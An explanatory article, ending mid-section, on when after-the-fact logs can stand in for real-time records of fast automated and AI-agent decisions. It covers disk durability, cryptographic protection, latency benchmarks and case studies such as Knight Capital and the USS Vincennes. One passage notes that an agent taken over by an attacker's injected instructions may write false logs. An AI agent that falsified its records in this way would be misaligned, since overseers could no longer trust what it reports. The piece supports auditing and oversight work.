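# Whether after-the-fact logs can replace real-time records when AI decisions take seconds

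## What a decision record is and when it comes into existence

A decision record is the stored account of one decision by an automated system. It includes the inputs, the version of the system, the output, the action taken and the time. Banks keep such records for payments that software approves or refuses. Companies increasingly keep them for AI agents, which are programs that usually run on a language model and act by calling other software, for instance to send an e-mail or issue a refund. The operator needs the records when an auditor, a customer or a regulator later asks what happened and on whose authority. The EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of automatic recording.

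Securing a record takes time, and some decisions must be made in seconds. Under EU law, instant payments in euros must finish within ten seconds. Attackers who broke into computer networks in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to reach a second system and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026), so software that cuts off an infected server may also have to act in seconds. The designer can make the action wait until its record is safe, or let the action go ahead and finish the record afterwards. The question is for which purposes and under which conditions a later log can replace a real-time record, and what drawbacks that has.

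### One blocked payment, five moments

Suppose a customer orders a transfer of 4,000 euros to an account opened yesterday. The bank's fraud model has two seconds to decide, and it blocks the transfer. The record of that block goes through five stages, though not always in the same order.

At the *decision*, the model's score crosses a threshold and the software selects "block", but nothing outside the program has changed yet. This step can be very quick. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes an experimental money-laundering detector for euro instant payments that took about 3 milliseconds per decision at the median and 8 at the 99th percentile, on simulated payments.

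The *release* is the moment the decision takes effect and nobody can hold it back. For the blocked transfer, that is when the refusal leaves the bank. The customer can complain and order the transfer again, so a mistaken block does limited damage. A payment let through by mistake is much harder to undo. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, transfers settle in seconds and are final. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims.

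Pix also shows that a payment can be released long after the decision to hold it. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious transfer for review for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night, which leaves plenty of time to save a record of that decision. If no analyst reviews the transfer in that time, it settles by default. A useful record of the release has to show that the transfer settled because the deadline passed, and that no person approved it.

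The *durable write* is the moment the record reaches storage in a form that survives a crash or power loss. The bank has a real-time record if this happens by the time of release, and an after-the-fact log if it happens later.

*Protection against alteration* usually comes later still. A log is tamper-evident if an inspector can detect a later change to it, and tamper-resistant if its records are hard to change or delete. Many systems protect records in batches. They periodically compute a checkpoint, which is a short cryptographic summary of the log so far, and the operator signs it or gives it to someone else.

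The *first reading* comes next. A fraud analyst might read the record the next morning, or a monitoring program might read it within a second, but some records are never read.

The table shows the blocked transfer at two banks, one that answers the customer first and one that writes the record first. The times are illustrative and count from when the customer's order arrives.

| Moment | Bank that answers first | Bank that writes first |
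|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| Release | 0.41 s | 0.43 s |
| Durable write | 0.90 s | 0.42 s |
| Protection against alteration | 60 s | 60 s |
| First reading | next morning | next morning |

The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record is safe from loss or alteration. If the bank that answers first had a crash in the half second after release, it would have a blocked customer and no record of why. The bank that writes first avoids this risk. Both banks remain exposed to alteration for about a minute, because an administrator can delete the newest entry before the next checkpoint, however early it was written.

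In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) found a gap of this second kind when testing Oathpost, a carefully built service that checks each action of an AI agent against a policy and commits the decision to a database before it answers. Even so, the newest records in an exported log, up to several hundred at a time, had no checkpoint covering them yet.

Asking whether a log is real-time or after the fact means asking when the system writes the record, when the record becomes safe from crashes, when it becomes safe from people, and when somebody reads it. A system can do one of these quickly and another slowly. For example, a monitor might read a decision from memory a split second after its release, and a power cut might then erase the only copy.

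In every design, part of the record comes after the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight fields for the record of an agent's action. The action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, and the sources, code versions and delegated authority behind it all exist before the action is released. The effects exist only afterwards. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, makes the same division. The software stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process, but it carries out the effect and records the result in two separate operations. If it crashes between them, someone has to reconcile the call or safely repeat it.

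Shaw's tests, which deliberately broke parts of the system while requests came in, showed the difference between recording a decision and carrying it out. The calling program had a two-second deadline. Of the decisions it received, 4,548 (3.6%) arrived too late, and another 287 requests got no answer although the log held a decision for each. A program that refuses to act without a timely answer would have refused all of these requests, including those recorded as "allow". An auditor who assumed that every recorded decision was carried out would wrongly conclude that those requests had been allowed.

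### Memory, storage and the wait between them

A computer's memory is fast but loses its contents when the power fails, while storage, such as a disk or solid-state drive, is slower but keeps them. When a program writes to a file, the operating system normally holds the data in memory and copies it to storage a little later, which is called a buffered write. In the bank's case, the program hands the record to the operating system and sends the refusal, and the record reaches the disk half a second later. If only the program crashes in that half second, the operating system can still save the record, but if the whole machine loses power, the record is lost.

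With a synchronous write, the program waits for the disk to confirm the record. On Linux, it calls the function fsync, which moves the data to the device and blocks until the device reports that the transfer is complete, according to the Linux manual's *fsync(2)*. The bank's program would hold back the refusal until then.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains why every design must choose whether to answer before or after the record is saved. If the system gives the caller an answer before the record reaches either memory or storage, the machine can fail in between and leave the caller with an answer that no record backs. Moving the logging to a background task only changes when this failure can happen, and a cryptographic proof can't cover a record that no longer exists. Beshane's prototype attaches a signed receipt to each answer, stating whether the record was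 already durable. Even a receipt marked "durable" depends on the operating system and the disk behaving as documented.

Databases offer the same choice as a setting. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, normally confirms a change only once it is on disk. With "asynchronous commit" it confirms earlier and runs faster. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a hosted copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, advises against the setting when someone will rely on the confirmation to act outside the database. Its example is a bank recording a cash machine's payout. It then gives event logging as a case that doesn't need this guarantee. A decision record fits both descriptions because it is a log entry that people rely on to move money, so a team that thinks of it as "just logging" can easily pick the wrong setting.

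Shaw illustrates the consequence with an agent that issues an authorized $450 refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the log passes its integrity check because it is only shorter, and nothing in it shows that a refund is missing. Shaw then reproduced this outcome on a test machine by switching on asynchronous commit and killing the database. Over five runs, seven decisions disappeared after callers had received them, and every log still passed the check.

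Seven missing records among the thousands of requests in those runs would not matter for many purposes, but Arslan (2026) argues in *Janus* that the missing records are unlikely to be a random few. A log that an agent's own process writes beside the action stops when that process crashes, and may be false when an attacker's instructions have taken over the agent, which is when people go looking for it. Arslan's system therefore holds an action until the record of its permission is durably stored. NovaFabric, another recording system for agents, has the opposite priority, that capture "must never stall or fail the agent" (quoted in Arslan, 2026).

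### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Someone with access to the disk can still tamper with a record that survives a crash. Three cryptographic tools help protect against this, and structures such as hash chains and Merkle trees build on them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two key properties: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. If someone changes 4,000 euros to 400 in the bank's record, the record's hash no longer matches the old one. This exposes the change only if the old hash is stored where the forger can't replace it, because anyone can compute a new hash for the altered record.

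A message authentication code adds a secret key that the writer and the checker share. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* defines it as a cryptographic checksum for detecting accidental and intentional changes. The fraud system attaches a code to its record, and the log server, which has the same key, recomputes the code from the altered record and gets a different result. But whoever runs the log server could use that key to forge a record with a valid code, so the code can't settle a dispute between the operators of the two systems.

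A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, and it does not hide the content. The bank signs its record, and an outside auditor can verify the signature without being able to produce one. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a signature establishes where data came from and that they are unchanged. It also provides non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

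All of this protects what the program wrote, whether or not it is true. Arslan acknowledges that anyone with the signing key in Janus can write a false but entirely consistent history.

### Three meanings of "after the fact"

People use the phrase for three situations that carry quite different risks.

Sometimes "after-the-fact" means that the system writes or secures the log late. For example, Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against an organisation's rules, holds its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically and drops the oldest entries when space runs out, according to Shaw. A late log can still contain information captured at the time of the decision. Abolfadl's detector saves its log in the background so that a slow disk cannot delay a payment, but it captures the model version, the code revision and the explanation when it decides. The delay does no harm if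 the machine stays up until the save and nobody tampers with the entry in the meantime.

Sometimes the system secures the record before release and a person reads it weeks later. Oathpost's log works this way, and where crashes are concerned it is a real-time record. Reading it late doesn't weaken it as evidence, but it does mean that nobody used it to stop the payment or later ones like it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a scheme called CatchBench that separates these uses by distinguishing the steps recorded so far in an unfinished run from the record of a finished one.

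The third situation is a reconstruction, an account that investigators put together later from other traces. They may have no log, or one with too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can work out from the log what the agent did.

For the blocked transfer, a bank without a record could retrieve the customer's order, rebuild the account's history as it stood at that second, and run the model again. Abolfadl's results suggest caution about trusting the answer. Automated tests of the code that computes an account's history found three errors that human reviewers had missed. One of them gave every new account a previous payment it had never made. When Abolfadl converted the trained model to another file format, the average score moved by less than one ten-millionth, yet 774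 of 303,129 decisions changed. An error rate of about one in 400 may be good enough for estimating how often the model blocks honest customers. But the customer with the 4,000 euros wants to know about one decision, and a re-run on slightly different software can't establish what the original model did. If the surviving traces don't settle what happened, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* has the auditor return the verdict "undecidable" and name the missing record.

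## Which uses of a record can wait until after the action

A customer whose transfer the bank blocked can wait a few days for an explanation based on the decision records. The bank's fraud team can't wait that long for the same records if the model has started to block every transfer to a new account, because more customers run into the fault every minute.

To prevent a wrong action, a person or program needs the right information before the action is released. To stop a run of wrong actions or undo one, they need it while the damage is still growing or the action can still be undone, which may mean within seconds or weeks. Explaining a decision, working out who was responsible, compensating the people harmed and improving the system can usually wait for months if the record survives, although the fault can recur until somebody repairs it.

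Officials investigated the following three failures in enough detail to test this division.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that fighter aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, had recorded the flight on tape. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the tapes with what the crew remembered.

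| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet |
| 06:50 | Crew members hear a report of an F-14 |
| 06:51 | The ship tells its command that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | The aircraft passes 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet; the captain holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | The captain has received correct altitudes up to this point |
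| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | The missiles hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain turned the key, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing height. The tapes showed that it had been climbing steadily since take-off.

The tape revealed the correct altitude too late, but the crew's consoles had also shown it at the time. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US forces in the region, pointed out that the petty officer's console displayed a steady climb. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have seen the same by glancing at his own console. He passed the warning on unchecked, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was watching large screens that couldn't display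 altitude in real time. A faster or safer recording would not have changed any of this. The crew needed a display or an automatic check that showed the captain the climb before he fired.

Even an accurate altitude report might not have saved the flight. Crist thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it alone would have decided the matter. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and hadn't answered warnings, and Crowe noted that it could still have attacked from its true altitude.

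The tapes were very useful for explaining the event afterwards. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's account, so an inquiry based on testimony alone could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. The first public account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found it was climbing inside the corridor. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia had used the tapes to recover the plane's position second by second and every button the console operators pressed. Fogarty signed the report 25 days after the shooting, which was soon enough to correct the public account.

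The tapes left two questions open. One was why the petty officer had seen a descent. The inquiry called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and found it most reasonable that people under stress who expect an attack may reject data that don't fit. The other was the source of a brief identification signal that the ship had picked up once and that the crew associated with F-14s. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but nobody could confirm that.

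The inquiry also led Crowe to recommend looking for a way to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A future crew could then see during an encounter what investigators of this shooting learned afterward from a tape.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its order-routing program cost it more than $460 million, though warnings had come well before the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described the fault in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

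The program ran on eight servers, splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending those to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on, so when customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they started the old function again.

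That function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without retesting the old function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's software did register that they were complete, but it didn't send that information to the router.

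The program made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's computers had been e-mailing warnings to a group of staff since 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. Orders meant for early trading had triggered an error message that named both the router and the old function, and the computers sent 97 e-mails with this message before the opening. Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. According to the SEC, a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the losses.

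Once trading began, senior staff noticed an unusual position building up in one of the firm's accounts. They were using a monitoring tool that showed positions after the trades, raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the account limits. When volumes were high, as they were that morning, it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within seconds.

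Even after staff noticed the problem, they couldn't quickly tell where the positions in the account had come from, because it mixed positions from several sources. They had no written procedure for such an incident and tried to repair the program while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which reactivated the old function there too. A record is useful in an emergency only if it shows which part is at fault and reaches someone who can switch the system off.

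In October 2013, more than 14 months later, the SEC could still use the records to assign responsibility. It traced the failure to the missed server, the reused setting and the 2005 change.

### Five seconds for an alert

EU law sets a time limit for this kind of warning. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. While such a firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk-control function must monitor its trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. It must also have what traders call a kill function, which can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

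Knight's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second on average. If an alert had taken the full five seconds, the program would have made about 7,400 trades by then and lost about $850,000, assuming the final loss built up evenly. If a person had then needed another minute to react, the loss would have reached about $11 million. These are rough estimates, since the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Still, a prompt alert and a working off-switch could have prevented most of the loss.

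A kill function could not have prevented the first few thousand trades, because it cancels only orders that have not yet led to a trade. The same regulation therefore also requires checks before an order is released, such as limits on its price, value and volume. It allows much more time for detecting suspected market manipulation. The firm's surveillance system must be able to replay stored orders and trades, but it may deliver its alerts at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The regulation thus sets different deadlines for preventing a bad order, stopping a faulty algorithm and detecting misconduct.

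The five-second limit applies to the alert, not to storage, so a firm may save every order before sending it and still break the rule because its monitoring is slow. The regulation doesn't specify how quickly people must react, and Knight lost much of its time at that stage.

### The share-market crash of 6 May 2010

Two years before Knight's failure, the whole US share market crashed, and at first nobody could explain why. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

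An automatic pause in trading of the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades at CME Group's exchange in Chicago, helped to stop the fall in the futures market. According to the IFM, a US non-profit that teaches about financial markets, the exchange's computers halted trades in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The pause came exactly at the day's low. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The computers could trigger it without data on who was selling or why, because they only had to detect that the next trades would push the price below a set range.

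The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. According to CME Group's account of the day, shares in the consultancy Accenture hit their low of one cent more than two minutes later, while the futures were already rising.

Finding out what had happened took far longer. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had no common record of the orders, so their staff had to collect and combine the separate records of exchanges, brokers and other trading venues. After twelve days they published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which described rebuilding even a few hours of such trading as an enormous task. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final version to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. That version traced the fall in large part to one investor's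 automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The selling program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price.

The delay didn't stop regulators from acting. In June 2010, well before the final report, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares. Regulators didn't need to know who had started the fall to see that a share shouldn't trade at one cent. But until the autumn they couldn't say with any confidence whether the cause was a mistake, manipulation or ordinary selling, so they couldn't say whether anyone should be held responsible.

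### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC responded to the scattered records with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that tracks orders for US shares and options from the first instruction to the trade or cancellation. The SEC's first draft of the rule, published a few weeks after the crash, would have made firms report most events in real time. Under the final version, Rule 613, adopted in July 2012, exchanges and brokers must record each event when it happens but have until eight o'clock the next morning to report it. That deadline is early enough for an investigation but far too late to stop a failure like Knight's, which was over in 45 minutes.

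Even with this easier deadline, the database's yearly cost grew from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, an analysis by the US law firm Katten. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the way the SEC had divided the cost. The main reason, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, was that the SEC hadn't properly justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers.

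The system was still operating in late 2026, but its future form was undecided. In April the SEC asked the public whether to abolish the database. On 20 November it proposed keeping the database and running it directly, as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The plan would repeal Rule 613, fund the system from the federal budget and save more than $100 million a year. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), 29 exchanges and associations currently share responsibility for the system, and comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027.

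Some of the cost-saving and privacy measures limit what an investigator can later find. Earlier in 2026 the SEC permanently ended the reporting of investors' personal details to the database, so an investigator has to ask the broker who placed an order. *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (Markets Media, 2026) reports further cuts that the SEC approved in March. Three years of data would have been ample for Knight, but the code change behind that failure was seven years old, and tracing it depended on the firm's own records. Even a use that can wait needs the record to still exist, so whoever sets the retention period should start from the slowest use, which is often a lawsuit or a fault that nobody notices for years.

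### When an action can be undone

Many automated actions can be reversed, and for these there is a good argument that prompt review afterwards is enough. The harm from one mistake has three parts:

harm = (harm per hour × hours until correction) + cost of undoing + harm that can't be undone

Quick review reduces the first part. A check before release can avoid all three parts, but it delays every action, including the correct ones. If the third part is close to zero and the other two are small, it is better to let the action go ahead and correct the few mistakes afterwards.

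An online shop's AI agent might change 10,000 prices a day and get 100 of them wrong. If a person spent five minutes checking each change before it took effect, the new prices would be late by 833 hours in total. If staff instead found and reversed each wrong price within an hour, the shop would have at most 100 hours of wrong prices. Later review is better, even before counting the reviewers' wages, unless a wrong price does more than eight times as much harm per hour as an outdated one.

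The argument depends on the reviewer knowing that the action took place. The refund that vanished from the log in Shaw's example was easy to reverse in principle, but nobody would have known to reverse it. Reversible actions therefore need a record that survives more than they need a check before release.

Reversing an action doesn't always undo the harm. The shop can restore a price in a second, but if a customer has already bought at the wrong one, the shop must honour the sale or cancel it and annoy the customer. Pix has a recovery scheme, but it gets little of the money back. Undoing one unwanted trade costs little, but Knight had to undo 4 million, and it lost $460 million selling the shares it had bought by mistake.

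Undoing an action can also shift the harm to someone else. On 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which they could do because they had a record of every trade. But an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back. A trader who had bought at a very low price and already resold the shares could lose the purchase and still have to deliver on the sale. The final report on the crash noted that doubt about which trades will stand can make traders less willing to trade in a crisis, when the market needs them. The prospect of reversal can therefore make the original problem worse.

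The argument fails for a missile launch, because all the harm lies in the third part of the sum, which no review, however prompt, can reduce. The tapes from the Vincennes were accurate and survived, and the investigators used them well, but only a check before the launch could have helped the people on Flight 655. Most actions of an AI system are harder to reverse than a price change and easier than a missile launch. A designer should judge them by what reversal would achieve in practice for everyone affected, given the number of actions the system could take before anyone notices.

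The table sets out the deadline for each use.

| Use of the record | Deadline | Does an after-the-fact log suffice? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a wrong action | Before release | No; this takes a check on live information | The altitude of Flight 655 |
| Stopping a run of wrong actions | Seconds to minutes after the first | Only alongside live monitoring and a way to switch the system off | Knight's 97 e-mails; the EU's five-second alerts |
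| Undoing an action | While reversal still works | Yes, if the record survives and someone reviews it in time | The trades cancelled after 6 May 2010 |
| Explaining the decision | Days to months | Yes, if the record survives with enough detail | The tapes from the Vincennes |
| Assigning responsibility | Months to years | Yes, if nobody could have altered the record unnoticed | The SEC's order against Knight |
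| Compensating those harmed | Before the time limit for claims | Yes, if the record shows who was affected and how | The customer with the blocked transfer |
| Improving the system | Before the fault recurs | Yes, though each delay leaves the fault in place | Trading pauses for individual shares |

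## How much delay a secure record adds to a decision

On most hardware, a single synchronous write takes between a few microseconds (millionths of a second) and about 6 milliseconds, so a system with two seconds to make a decision can easily wait for it. The delay becomes a problem when decisions arrive faster than the disk can save them.

### Three modes and a receipt

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks requests to an AI model against a policy. It lets the user choose among three modes for recording the result, because a system that answers before saving the record cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

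In buffered mode, the prototype responds without waiting for the disk. With data synchronization, it waits until the disk confirms that the record's contents have been written. With full synchronization, it also waits for the file's metadata to be written, such as the time of the last change.

The signed receipt contains a field showing whether the record was durable, the request's identifier, hashes of the request and the record, and the record's number in the sequence. A bank could program its payment system to act only on receipts marked durable. A caller who had kept a receipt for the refund that vanished in Shaw's example could also ask the operator for the matching record, and would discover the gap if the operator couldn't produce it.

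If a write fails, the prototype stops altogether, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. If a caller gives up waiting, for example because the disk is slow, and sends the same request again, the prototype returns the original decision and receipt without adding a second log entry.

Other designs use receipts to tie an action to the rule that allowed it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, in which the agent and the service that enforces the rules both sign the receipt as soon as the policy check ends. But a program can sign a receipt in memory long before the disk has saved anything, so a signature alone, unlike Beshane's extra field, doesn't show the caller whether the record would survive a crash.

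### What the benchmark measured

Beshane tested the prototype on one Apple computer with an M4 Pro chip. The benchmark compared the three modes with the policy check alone, for one, four and eight workers sending requests at once and for prompts of three lengths. Each of the 36 combinations ran 20 times, in random order, with 1,000 measured requests per run. These are the results for four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

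| Mode | Median delay | 99th percentile | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check alone | 0.94 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Buffered signed record | 142 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronization | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Full synchronization | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made each request about 113 times slower than buffering did, but most of the 16 milliseconds is spent in a queue. The prototype saves one record at a time to keep them in strict order, so with four workers a request usually waits behind three others. The median was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 requests per second. Spreading the log over several files didn't help, because every record still had to pass through the same lock to get its number.

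The buffered figure also includes queueing. A single worker processed 30,884 buffered requests a second, or about 32 microseconds each, including hashing and signing. The cryptography therefore accounts for very little of the time needed to write a durable record.

The two synchronous modes took the same time, probably because they are the same operation on an Apple computer. Beshane wrote the prototype in Rust, and *Auto merge of #60121*, a change to that language's standard library, made both synchronous calls use Apple's strictest command. According to Apple's manual, this command tells the drive to move all its buffered data to permanent storage. On Linux the two modes can differ a lot, so a designer shouldn't assume from this table that the stricter one adds no extra delay.

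The benchmark left out the network and the AI model, and its policy was one fixed set of text patterns. It also didn't test key management or several machines working together. Each worker waited for an answer before sending its next request, so a backlog could never build up as it would in a service open to the public.

An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI reported performance figures for a design that produced its proofs in the background. Beshane acknowledges that the released prototype did not reproduce those figures, and rebuilt the system around the wait for the disk. Other measurements showing that a secure log adds almost no delay may not include that wait.

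### The same write on other drives

The choice of drive can change the delay more than a hundredfold. *Using Postgres pg_test_fsync tool for testing low latency writes* (2025) compared two solid-state drives in the same server. A synchronous write took 5.6 milliseconds on a consumer model, the Samsung 990 Pro, and 25 microseconds on a Micron model for data centres. Writing one record at a time, the Samsung could therefore save about 180 records a second and the Micron about 40,000.

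Capacitors let many data-centre drives confirm a synchronous write sooner than consumer drives can. Writing to flash memory is slow, so drives first hold new data in a small, fast memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A consumer drive has to move the data to flash before it can correctly confirm the write. A drive with capacitors can confirm it at once, because they store enough energy to finish the move after a power cut. If the capacitors fail, a power cut can destroy a record that the drive has already confirmed.

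*SSDs, power loss protection and fsync latency* (2026) found a similar gap. Two data-centre drives took 1.6 and 12.4 microseconds to confirm a small write, while the same Samsung model took 3 milliseconds. The consumer-grade Crucial T500 took 0.9 milliseconds, although websites list it as having protective capacitors. Product descriptions are therefore unreliable, and a designer should measure the actual drive. The test tool comes free with PostgreSQL and runs for a few seconds per method.

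### One decision, and a thousand a second

The bank must decide on the blocked transfer within two seconds. A wait of 16 milliseconds takes up 0.8% of that time, and the 99th-percentile wait of 34 milliseconds takes up 1.7%. A bank that handled a few such transfers a second would have no reason to skip the wait.

If 1,000 decisions arrive every second and the system saves 240, the backlog grows by 760 a second. After about 0.63 seconds it reaches 480 records, which take two seconds to write, so every decision that arrives from then on misses a two-second deadline. A longer deadline only postpones the problem. With a ten-second deadline, the same happens to decisions that arrive after about three seconds.

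Delays grow even before the system reaches its limit, because decisions don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and every write takes equally long, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a record's own write begins:

average wait = write time × u / (2 × (1 − u))

If each write takes 4 milliseconds, the average wait is 2 milliseconds when half the disk's capacity is in use, 18 at 90% and 198 at 99%. Capacity should therefore be well above the busiest minute's traffic. A bank with 5 million payments a day averages only 58 a second, which Beshane's prototype could save one by one. If the bank's peak is ten times its average, the prototype would fall behind by more than 300 records a second when the most customers are waiting.

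High volume also makes a restart slower. Beshane's prototype checks its whole log before it accepts new requests, which took 0.67 seconds for 100,000 records. If the time grew in proportion to the number of records, a day's log at 1,000 decisions a second would take almost ten minutes to check. A busy service would need to divide its log into shorter parts or keep a second machine ready.

### Writing records in groups

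Databases have long handled the volume problem with a technique called group commit. *Multi-Tier Buffer Management and Storage System Design for Non-Volatile Memory* (2019) describes how the database collects the log records of several transactions in memory and sends them to the drive in a single write. The database answers the callers only after that write, so a crash cannot erase the record of an answer a caller has already received.

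The method works because a large write takes little longer than a small one. In the 2026 drive tests, the Crucial drive completed 1,083 synchronous writes a second at 16 kilobytes each and 727 a second at 2 megabytes each, so it stored about 86 times as much data per second with the larger writes.

A drive that needs 4 milliseconds per write, as in the benchmark, can make 250 writes a second. If each write holds 100 records and takes no longer than a write with one record, the drive saves 25,000 records a second instead of 250, which is 25 times what the service with 1,000 decisions a second needs.

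The program should start a new write as soon as the last one ends and include whatever records have arrived in the meantime, rather than wait for 100 to collect. At 1,000 decisions a second, waiting for 100 would leave the first record in each group in memory for about 99 milliseconds before its write began. Starting each write immediately puts about four records in each group. A new record waits up to 4 milliseconds for the current write to finish and another 4 for its own, so the total delay is between 4 and 8 milliseconds and averages 6. At 25,000 decisions a second, the groups grow to 100 records and the delay stays the same.

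Some systems write at fixed intervals instead. *Guaranteeing Recoverability via Partially Constrained Transaction Logs* (2019) tested several database logging methods. Two of them saved records in groups every 5 milliseconds and had delays of around 5 milliseconds when few workers were active. The delays rose with more workers because each write took longer. PostgreSQL can pause briefly before a write so that more transactions can join it, but by default it skips the pause unless at least five others are in progress, since otherwise few are likely to join.

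Group commit can be very slow when the interval between commits is long. *Weakly Durable High-Performance Transactions* (2021) compared it with a database that confirms transactions at once and saves them later. At 300,000 operations a second, the delay under group commit was about 100,000 times as long. With the faster method, a crash could erase transactions that were confirmed but not yet saved, so for a decision record the comparison mainly shows how much group commit's delay depends on the interval.

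Another, smaller drawback of grouping is that a failed write leaves every caller in the group without an answer. Beshane's prototype doesn't group its disk writes. It signs records in batches, but only after saving them, so the batching doesn't reduce the load on the disk.

### Waiting for a copy elsewhere

A synchronous write protects the record against a crash, but a fire or a failed drive can still destroy the only copy. Beshane's receipts don't guarantee a second copy. Many databases can wait for one before they confirm a transaction, and PostgreSQL has a setting for how much of the writing and copying must finish first.

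Storage in the same data centre adds little delay. *SSDs, power loss protection and fsync latency* tested a Google cloud volume that the server reaches over a network. Confirming a small write took 0.6 to 0.7 milliseconds with the stricter of two Linux commands, and less than 0.05 milliseconds with the other, which skips some metadata. Including the write itself, the server saved about 800 records a second with the stricter command.

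Over longer distances, the speed of light sets a minimum delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. If the drive there takes 4 milliseconds to save the record, the total is at least 14 milliseconds, or 0.7% of a two-second deadline. At 10,000 kilometres, the total is at least 104 milliseconds, or about 5%. The system can write its local copy at the same time, so it waits only for the slower of the two writes.

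A program that waits for a reply to each record before sending the next can save only about 70 records a second over 1,000 kilometres. It can save more by sending records in groups, or by sending the next record before the reply arrives. Distance still delays each decision, but it doesn't have to limit the number of decisions per second.

### The slowest writes

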